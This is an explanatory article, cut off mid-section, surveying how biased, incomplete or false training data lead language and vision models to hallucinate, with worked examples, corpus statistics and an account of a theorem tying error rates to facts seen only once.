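# How Biased and Incomplete Training Data Produce Hallucinated Outputs in Language and Vision Models

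## What is a hallucination, and what can be wrong with training data?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that is fluent or realistic but false or unsupported by the model's input. The term applies to written answers, translations, speech transcripts and pictures. Language models, which produce text, and vision models, which interpret or produce images, learn from very large collections of material, mostly from the internet. These collections cover some people, places and languages far more fully than others. One explanation of hallucination is that models make up plausible content where this coverage is thin or lopsided.

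In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of hallucination in text. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in the autumn.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made realistic pictures of familiar things and edited them so that some part appeared in an unusual number, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, to count the part. When the edit had removed something, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, the models gave the normal number about two times in three, reporting a part that was not in the picture.

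### Why a model always has something to answer

A model's training corpus is the text, images or audio it learns from. Learning has two main stages. In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Over the whole corpus, the procedure is designed to minimise the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text the way similar texts in the corpus continue. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, so that it follows instructions, repeats fewer popular misconceptions and sometimes declines to answer.

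Image generators similarly learn which pictures go with which descriptions. Vision-language models usually build on a language model, so they may apply expectations learned from text to questions about a picture, as Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision Language Models are Biased*.

A language model in pretraining must always predict a next word, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this requirement to guess at every step as a basic incentive to hallucinate. A base model produces "I don't know" only where the corpus makes it a likely continuation. If the question is someone's birthday, there are 365 possible answers, ignoring leap years, and 364 of them are wrong. A model that has learned perfectly how people write dates, but nothing about the person in question, will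 still write a date. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, though DeepSeek-V3 still answered after post-training and an explicit invitation to abstain.

A model's prior is what it treats as likely before it takes account of the particular input. Most of the time the prior helps. On the unedited pictures in *CounterCount*, the models counted correctly 91.6% of the time, and an expectation of four legs can only have improved that score. On the edited pictures, the models' accuracy fell to 49.5%, while people who saw the same images for a few seconds got 97.5% right.

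### What the word covers

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. Kalai and colleagues caution that hallucination in language models is fundamentally different from that experience. The borrowed word has also had several meanings.

Computer vision researchers were using the term "hallucination" by 2000, for something desirable. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) wanted to enlarge the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record, up to eight times in each direction. Ordinary enlargement smooths between the existing pixels, which gives a blurry image. Their program instead learned a prior from photographs of faces. At each point of the new image, it found the training face whose coarse version best matched the input there and took the fine detail from that face. Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated."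 The enlarged faces had eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. The method beat ordinary enlargement only on faces, and it did worse on a mixed set of mostly outdoor pictures. Baker and Kanade said that the process adds no new information, but they expected a person shown the enlarged face to feel much more confident about whether they had seen it before. This added confidence without added information is also the danger of hallucination.

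Researchers working on text later adopted the word to describe a fault. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the idea to 2019 work on machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, overlooking the earlier use in vision. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. As language models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements in general. Liu and colleagues show how these meanings can conflict using the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text supplied, while someone who works on factual questions might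 call it correct.

Hallucinations are usually classified by what the output conflicts with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the world or the corpus, and the input neither confirms nor refutes it. Kalai's three birthdays are an example, as is a case from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) in which a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong, and the model praises its unique collections of novels.

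Researchers disagree about whether to judge hallucinations against the world or the training corpus. Bang and colleagues favor the corpus. If a model whose data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they count the answer as outdated but not hallucinated, because it agrees with everything the model could have learned. By the same rule, a model that repeats a falsehood from its corpus does not hallucinate. This rule correctly attributes such errors to the corpus, but a user who receives a false answer cannot tell whether it came from there, and few outsiders can inspect the corpus. The wider definition counts both answers as hallucinations and treats their cause as a separate question.

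The first studies of hallucination in models that describe pictures looked for objects that a caption mentioned but the image lacked, a fault known as object hallucination. Later work widened the term to include wrong attributes, wrong relations between objects and eventually any inaccuracy, according to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The annotation guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) also includes answers that are more specific than the image allows. If the picture shows a generic tropical beach, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination even if the beach really is in Thailand, because the picture doesn't show the location. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

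### Gaps, skews and falsehoods

Three different things can be wrong with a corpus, and each should leave a different trace in the errors.

A gap is a fact that the corpus rarely or never records. Einstein's birthday appears in countless documents, but a private person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all. When asked about a gap, we should expect a model to give the right kind of detail but get it wrong. Since nothing favours one wrong answer over another, the answer should change from one attempt to the next. The three birthdays fit this pattern, as do the replies Kalai and colleagues got when they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles on algorithms or machine learning, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, although the true year was 2001.

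A skew is a mismatch between how often something appears in the corpus and how often it occurs in the world or in use. Watch advertisements, for example, nearly always set the hands at 10:10, a position that a real dial shows for one minute in 720. A skew should produce the same error every time, in favour of the over-represented case. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks without naming a time, and in 67% of the pictures all three clocks showed 10:10. When the request gave three other times in digits, the 20 current models among them drew all three correctly in only 34% of pictures, and in 21% every clock still showed 10:10. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also found that 10:10 was the most common result for four generators, at 26% to 48% of the readable clocks, although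 the requested times varied.

Cazzaniga acknowledges that the experiment measures the default but does not identify its origin. The idea that models learned it from advertising photographs in their training data is a presumption, though a very natural one. The default does not constrain every model, since two of the current generators drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Skew and gaps can also be hard to distinguish, because a corpus with many clocks at 10:10 may contain very few at 2:35.

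A falsehood in the data is an untrue statement in the corpus. For example, some conspiracy websites say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and a model trained on them may repeat the claim. The resulting error should be a copy of a statement in the corpus, so a search should find the original.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, ran that kind of search for models that are now several generations old. They sorted errors by whether the corpus contained the correct fact, an incorrect one (or a true one out of context), or neither. The results varied by type of error. When models invented names of software packages, 38% to 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, appeared in the text searched, often as the name of something other than a public package. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared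 in the same document, so there was little to copy. When models named the wrong university for US senators, the corpus often contained the right one.

These results are less certain because only one of the models had a published corpus, and the researchers searched stand-ins for the rest. Still, the senator example is hard to explain by missing data alone. A model can answer wrongly even when the fact is in its training data. The sorting cannot show whether such an error comes from a skew in the data, where a more common association overrides a rarer one, or from something unrelated to the data.

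In ordinary speech, "bias" implies unfairness, but in the study of hallucination it often means only a statistical skew. Vo and colleagues showed five models a version of the three-striped Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, along with other altered logos, animals, flags and game boards. They define the "bias rate" as the share of answers that match common knowledge instead of the picture, and it averaged about 76%. Miscounting stripes isn't unfair to anyone, but over-represented associations also include the one between old age and forgetfulness, which Vo and colleagues mention from earlier research, and that skew is unfair to older people. Whether a skew harms anyone depends on what it concerns and how people use the output.

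### Explanations that do not start from the data

Surveys list many causes of hallucination besides training data. Cossio groups causes under data, model and prompt, while Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, look for them at six stages of development, including model evaluation. Three causes other than data matter most for testing the claim that data are responsible.

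A model can hallucinate simply because it is weak at the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. A gap in the training data can't explain this, because the question contains all the information needed to answer it. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before answering, so it spells out the word and counts correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, DeepSeek-V3's error came from the model itself.

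The equivalent for images is poor visual perception. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary tasks, visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers by leading models, and more time to reason barely helped with pictures. A model might therefore miscount legs because of poor perception rather than because of its prior. Alzahrani and colleagues address this objection by examining which wrong numbers the models gave. Poor counting should produce scattered errors, but 77% of the errors on edited pictures were exactly the normal count. Weak counting probably contributes too, since accuracy on those pictures fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

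Another rival explanation is that training rewards guessing. Of ten widely used tests of language models that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model for high scores trains it to guess when it is uncertain. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3 offered a birthday at all. It is a much weaker explanation for why a generated clock shows 10:10, since a reward for guessing does not favour any particular guess.

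The last is a poor input, such as a question unlike anything in training, a blurred picture, or no picture at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues prefer to call this a "mirage" because the model invents the input itself rather than just a detail of it, but it meets the wider definition of a hallucination. They also asked Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, to describe and diagnose nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each of five kinds. Diseases far outnumbered normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. The missing image explains why these answers were wrong, but the preference for disease must have come from somewhere else, presumably from training.

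## Whose words and pictures are in the training data, and whose are missing?

A fact or scene reaches a training corpus only if someone writes it down or photographs it and puts the result online, a web crawler finds it, and the developer's filters let it through. Each step leaves out some people and places more than others, and the losses add up. A poor rural district is less likely to be online or to have a newspaper on the web, and text from it is less likely to pass a filter built around professional writing.

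### Who is online, and who writes

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The gap is smaller between urban areas, where 82% are online, and rural areas, where 63% are. Mobile subscribers in low-income countries use about a sixth as much data each month as those in high-income countries.

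Far fewer people write for the internet than use it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews who produces the sources developers relied on most. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men, and few live in rural areas. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. For GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. In OpenWebText, a public replica of that collection, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the sites that supply the most are those of large British and American news organisations.

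People may also write in a language other than their own. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but English dominates the Philippine web, as *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in 30 languages, points out. The text that does exist in a language may also be about somewhere else. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) linked the people, places and organisations named in several datasets to countries. Only about 17% of those in a Swahili dataset belonged to the main Swahili-speaking countries, but more than 80% of those in the same project's Dholuo dataset belonged to Kenya, where most Dholuo speakers live. In four sets of questions, the size of a country's economy explained just over half of the variation in how often the country came up, while population explained 27% to 40%. These are small datasets for particular tasks, so they only hint at what the much larger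 pretraining corpora contain.

### What a crawler collects

Developers often build a text corpus from a crawl, a collection of web pages that a program gathers by following links. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a free one most months. Its March 2026 crawl holds 1.97 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *March 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In Common Crawl's 2026 statistics, 29.7% of pages have addresses ending in a European country code, 8.9% in an Asian one and 0.6% in an African one, although almost a fifth of humanity lives in Africa. The true African share could be higher, because another 45% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net and could come from anywhere.

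A program called CLD2 guesses the main language of each HTML page, and Common Crawl (2024) publishes each language's share of pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that these statistics put English at 40.6%, Turkish at 1.3%, Persian at 0.7% and Arabic at 0.65% in the July 2026 crawl. The table below uses the March 2026 shares and speaker numbers that *M-GATE* compiles. The last column gives the approximate number of pages per speaker, which is each share multiplied by the March crawl's 1.97 billion pages and divided by the number of speakers.

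| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 540 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 870 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 90 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 35 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 11 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 2,000 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 2.5 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001% | 3 |

Icelandic has almost as many pages as Tamil but less than half a percent as many speakers. The number of speakers is therefore a poor guide to how well a corpus covers a language. Wealth and internet access probably matter a good deal.

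A language's share depends on what one counts. English accounts for 49.6% of websites in a different survey that Mortazavi and colleagues cite, but 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages. Neither figure measures the amount of text, since a page with one sentence counts as much as one with a book chapter. A language can also have plenty of text overall but little of particular kinds. Persian has a public corpus of 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), yet Mortazavi and colleagues note that clinical notes, contracts, private conversation and regional usage remain sparse.

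When a language has few web pages, a handful of publishers can dominate them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb-2, a multilingual training corpus, comes from state media. The share is 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 6.8% for Khmer, but only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. Russian and Chinese state media publish a great deal, but their share is small because the corpus has so many other pages in those languages. A model trained on such a corpus learns a sizeable part of its Uyghur from the outlets of one or a few governments.

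Low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text, can also be missing from the data for whole months. In Common Crawl's separate news collection, English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each gain millions of articles a month. *Infini-News* (2026) compared them with five low-resource languages and found volumes ten thousand to a million times smaller. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in a language, and in others it found none, so the collection has no reporting in that language from those months.

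Modern corpora combine web crawls with books, code and, increasingly, text generated by other models. About 40% of the pretraining text of Microsoft's Phi-4 was generated this way, according to Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Since few developers publish their full mixture, crawl statistics are still the best public evidence of what models are trained on.

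### Why thin data are often wrong data

The language labels contain errors, and the errors are worst for the smallest languages. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked speakers of 109 languages and varieties to mark which lines of real web pages were in their language, then ran eight language detectors on the same lines. They scored each detector out of 100 with F1, which combines the share of a language's lines that the detector finds with the share of its labels for that language that are correct. Most detectors scored only in the 60s on the languages they cover. CLD2 did best, at 79, but it covers only 68 of the 109, and its average across all 109 was below 50.

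Language detectors mislabel text for several reasons. A detector cannot recognise a language it was never built for, and CLD2 covers only about 160 of the world's roughly 7,000. For many of the rest, the only text available for training a detector is religious, often the Bible, so the detector does poorly on everyday text such as a shop's website. Web text is also full of fragments, names and odd spellings, which are hard to classify. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) includes examples of a detector labelling an English reference containing a Nigerian author's name as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a French list of hotel rating categories as Maltese.

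When a language is rare online, even a detector with a low error rate can fill its corpus with text in other languages. GlotLID, the best of the high-coverage detectors that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested, wrongly assigned an average of 0.006% of other text to any given language across 1,351 languages. If a language made up 0.001% of the web, ten of every million pages would be in that language, and at this error rate the detector would add about sixty that were not. A corpus of all the pages with that label would therefore be mostly in other languages.

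In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) audited 205 language-specific collections from five large public datasets by having volunteers read samples from each. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The worst collections were mostly in low-resource languages.

Text in the right language can still be false. Wikipedia is one of the largest online sources of text in many small languages, and in September 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that machine translation had filled several editions with errors. When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, almost all of its roughly 1,500 articles had been written by people who did not speak Greenlandic, and a growing number came from machine translators. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. Volunteers working on four African-language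 editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. A translation system trained on the Greenlandic articles is learning from text that contains earlier systems' errors, and there is very little other Greenlandic text to outweigh them. Greenlandic accounts for about nine pages in a million in one Common Crawl release, according to figures in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025).

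Larger Wikipedia editions have the same problem but more people to catch it, while a small edition may have nobody who can read the articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a nonprofit that paid contractors to translate articles with language models. Editors who checked the translations found swapped sources and unsourced sentences, and an article on the French Senate election of 1879 cited unrelated material. The editors agreed to block any of these translators who kept adding content that failed verification.

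### What filters keep

Most of a raw web crawl is unsuitable for training because it contains repeated privacy notices, stray code, spam and pornography. Developers therefore filter it, and many filters score text by how closely it resembles writing the developer already trusts. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained a simple classifier on equal amounts of text from trusted sources (Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText) and from unfiltered Common Crawl, using words and short phrases to distinguish the two. A new document's quality score is the classifier's estimate of how likely it is to belong with the trusted sources.

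They then scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. The scores did not track the factual reliability of news sources, so a filter like this can discard an accurate account of a local event and keep a well-written false one. If only a school paper had covered the event, the training data would then have no record of it.

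Developers have tried many other filters since GPT-3's, including language models that grade each document, but some more recent work still scores text by how closely it resembles trusted text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a filter trained on OpenWebText and found that it removed 45% of the sentences in a Common Crawl sample. The filter was a poor safety measure, since it left in 69.3% of the sentences that other filters classed as harmful. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open pretraining corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

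Filters aimed at harmful content also remove text unevenly. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters, including a list of sexual words that developers have used to clean C4, a well-known corpus. The list is applied without regard to context. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, it flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student annotators who read a sample would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged. Neither this study nor that of Gururangan and colleagues trained a language model on the remaining text, so they show what filters remove but not how many false statements result.

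### What people leave out

People write about the unusual and leave out what every reader already knows, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Text would therefore misrepresent how often things happen even if everyone were online and nothing were filtered out. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted verbs in a very large body of text and found "murdered" about seven times as often as "blinked", which would suggest to a reader with no other information that murder is more common than blinking.

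Reporting bias affects descriptions as well as events. Someone who photographs unripe bananas may well caption the picture "green bananas", but few people bother to write "yellow bananas" under a picture of ripe ones. A model that judged the usual colour of bananas by counting adjectives would therefore tend to get it wrong.

Models do more than count adjectives, though, and encyclopaedias, textbooks and children's books do explain that bananas are yellow and dogs have four legs. The models that wrongly reported four legs in edited photographs had evidently learned the ordinary case very well, from text, pictures or both. Reporting bias should most harm what models learn about facts too obvious for a news story and too minor for a textbook, such as what is normally on a kitchen table or how often a routine medical scan finds nothing.

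### Pictures and faces

Photographs go through the same steps, but people also choose what is worth photographing. Many of the best-known image collections come from photo-sharing sites and search engines. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) reports which countries the images in ImageNet came from. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million pictures used to train a generation of vision models. About 45% came from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. China and India together supplied about 3%. In Open Images, a later collection from Google, the American share was 32%.

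Image generators need very large numbers of captioned pictures. LAION-5B, which Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues released in 2022, has 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. They took the pairs from Common Crawl, so the collection covers only what the crawl covers. About 40% of the captions are in English. They also discarded pairs that an existing model scored as poor matches between picture and caption. Pictures of things that were rare in that model's training data may have been more likely to be discarded.

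The way researchers collect photographs of faces skews their datasets. Training a face recognition system takes many photographs of each person, and these are easiest to find for celebrities. *Racial Faces in the Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2019) estimated the racial make-up of the common training sets. In CASIA-WebFace, which drew its faces from the film database IMDb, about 85% of the people were white. In MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft built from web photographs of 100,000 celebrities, 76% were white, 14.5% Black, 6.6% East Asian and 2.6% Indian. Software assigned these crude categories, but labelling errors are unlikely to account for differences this large.

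Test sets had the same skew. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) classified the skin tone of people in two face benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a system could have failed on every one of them and still scored above 95%.

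## Why do facts that were written down only once come out wrong?

Language models get obscure facts wrong much more often than famous ones, partly for statistical reasons. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model should make false statements even if its training corpus contains none, and that how often it does so can be estimated from the number of facts that appear only once in the corpus. Their proof is mainly about facts missing from the corpus. Models also get wrong many facts that are in their corpora, and experiments suggest that training stores these facts weakly or in a form that is hard to retrieve.

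### From checking statements to writing them

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and leave out gibberish, which current models rarely produce. Let V be the number of valid texts and E the number of errors. A base model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates is an error.

The recognition task is called "Is it valid?" Half of the texts come from the same source as the training corpus, and all of these are valid because the proof assumes that the source contains no falsehoods. The other half are errors picked at random. The test-taker labels each text as valid or as an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of wrong labels. Random guessing would mislabel half of the texts on average.

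Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1/E, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that, for any base model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

A model that often fails to recognise valid statements must therefore also write false ones, if the last two terms are small. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It covers the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and how often they occur in the language it is learning.

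The model can fail the test in two ways, and the factor of two arises in each. First, it can label a false text valid. Each false text makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Second, the model can label a valid text an error because it gives that text too little probability. If such texts make up 30% of the language, they make up 15% of the test, and the model gets all of them wrong. If the model is calibrated, 30% of what it writes must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can make up at most V/E of the model's output below the threshold, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be false.

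Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce the average −log p(x) that pretraining minimises, so training should remove the excess. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which showed good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after post-training.

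A model that never errs is easy to design. It could answer "I don't know" to everything, or copy out random documents from an accurate corpus. Either design gives no probability to the many true things that people write but the corpus lacks, so its δ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Both also fail at the aim of pretraining, which is to match how likely people are to write each text.

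The inequality holds for any system that learns how probable each text is, whether or not it must supply a next word at every step.

### Facts without a pattern

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that they can learn from other words. Birthdays have no such patterns, so knowing a million of them does not help a model predict another. Kalai and Vempala (2024) called such facts arbitrary in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which contains an earlier version of the theorem. One of their examples is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They contrast it with the statement that 572 is less than 120,523, which a model can check by learning a rule.

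If the corpus lacks someone's birthday, nothing in the model depends on the true date, so the proof can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the model favours, its labels for that person will be wrong half the time on average. Doubling that 50% error rate gives 100%, so the model should be wrong almost every time it gives that person a birthday.

A small example shows that the bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a language consists only of statements about the birthdays of 100 people, and none of those birthdays appears in the training data. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. Because the model has no information about the birthdays, it gives all 36,500 statements the same probability, 1/36,500. This is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model labels every statement an error and is wrong about the valid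 ones, which make up half the test. Since no statement is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 50% − 100/36,400, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

### Estimating what the corpus lacks

To predict the error rate for a whole corpus, one needs to know how often people state facts that the corpus lacks. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. This works because removing a random statement from the corpus also removes its fact only if that fact appears nowhere else. The share of statements whose facts appear only once is therefore roughly how often a new statement will contain a new fact.

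Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of statements. A calibrated base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about as high as the singleton rate.

Kalai and colleagues also say informally that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their formal definition can give a lower figure because it divides by the number of statements instead of the number of people. Suppose that a corpus gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 five times each. The birthdays given once belong to 20% of the people but account for only 200 of the 4,200 birthday statements, so the singleton rate is 4.8%. The formal rate gives more weight to famous people because the corpus mentions them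 more often, so someone who asked mostly about obscure people would see more errors than this rate suggests.

The full theorem includes corrections for chance. For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a corpus of 4,200 statements, the third term is greater than one, so the bound guarantees nothing, although Turing's estimate is still accurate on average. With 100 million statements, the term shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% would then have an error rate of at least 18%.

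Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to this minimum. It memorises every birthday in the corpus and guesses at random for everyone else. It gets all 200 of the once-mentioned birthdays right and errs only on birthdays missing from the corpus. The number of facts that appear once is used only to estimate how much is missing. The theorem therefore explains errors about facts that the corpus never recorded, but not why a model should get a fact wrong after seeing it once.

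Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why single mentions may not disappear as corpora grow to cover most of the web. First, developers remove duplicate documents, which leaves some facts with a single mention. Second, in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection gets. The web is full of meeting notes and minor posts whose details nobody repeats.

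### What the theorem does not explain

The theorem applies only to base models. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training can make a model behave somewhat more like that program, but it also makes the model less calibrated, and tests that reward guessing discourage models from saying "I don't know". The bound is conservative because it assumes an error-free corpus, and Kalai and colleagues expect the falsehoods in real corpora to raise error rates further.

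A more serious limit of this explanation is that it doesn't cover facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about these. Their main example is references to published articles, which language models are notorious for inventing. A published article normally appears in several indexes, on its authors' web pages and in their CVs, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all along with everything else.

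Kalai and colleagues list other causes unrelated to missing facts. One is using a model too weak for its task, as when DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Another example of a weak model is the trigram model, a standard type in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If both pronouns are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

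Some problems are too hard for any computer, such as deciphering a well-encrypted message. A model can also go wrong on a question unlike those in its corpus. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, it may answer lead, following the more familiar comparison in which lead is heavier than feathers. More complete data might help with unusual questions like this one, but it would not break a cipher or let a trigram model use more than the two preceding words.

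### Changing how many facts appear once

To test the theory, Miao and Kearns built corpora with different singleton rates (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025). They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a distribution that makes a few facts very common and most rare. By changing its shape, they could make anything from almost none to all of the facts appear only once.

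They then used 10,000 of these statements to train bigram models, which are simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model generated 10,000 more statements. Such a model can hallucinate by combining parts of true statements, for instance by following a director's name with the genre of one of the director's other films.

As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Under the theory's bound, a perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, so they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect. Because the number of statements was fixed, less repetition also meant more different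 facts to learn, so the experiment changed both how rare the facts were and how many there were.

Next, they made the models worse calibrated, without changing the corpus, by counting some training statements one extra time. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of a corpus of 5,000, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was greatest where many facts appeared only once. The models became overconfident about the statements counted again, so they generated those more often and made fewer uncertain guesses. Counting the entire corpus twice had no effect, because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

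Miao and Kearns also trained four small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 10,000 made-up biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced hallucination by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages had almost no effect on hallucination in any of the models.

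These results support the theory's claim that calibration and hallucination are linked, but repeating facts is not a dependable remedy. In T5-Small, accuracy on direct questions stopped improving after the repetition, while ordinary training continued to raise it slowly. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might output the repeated facts where they don't belong.

### Accuracy on rare facts in real corpora

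The long tail of a corpus is the many facts that each appear rarely. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy falls on these facts, using models with public training data. For each of thousands of quiz questions, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace.

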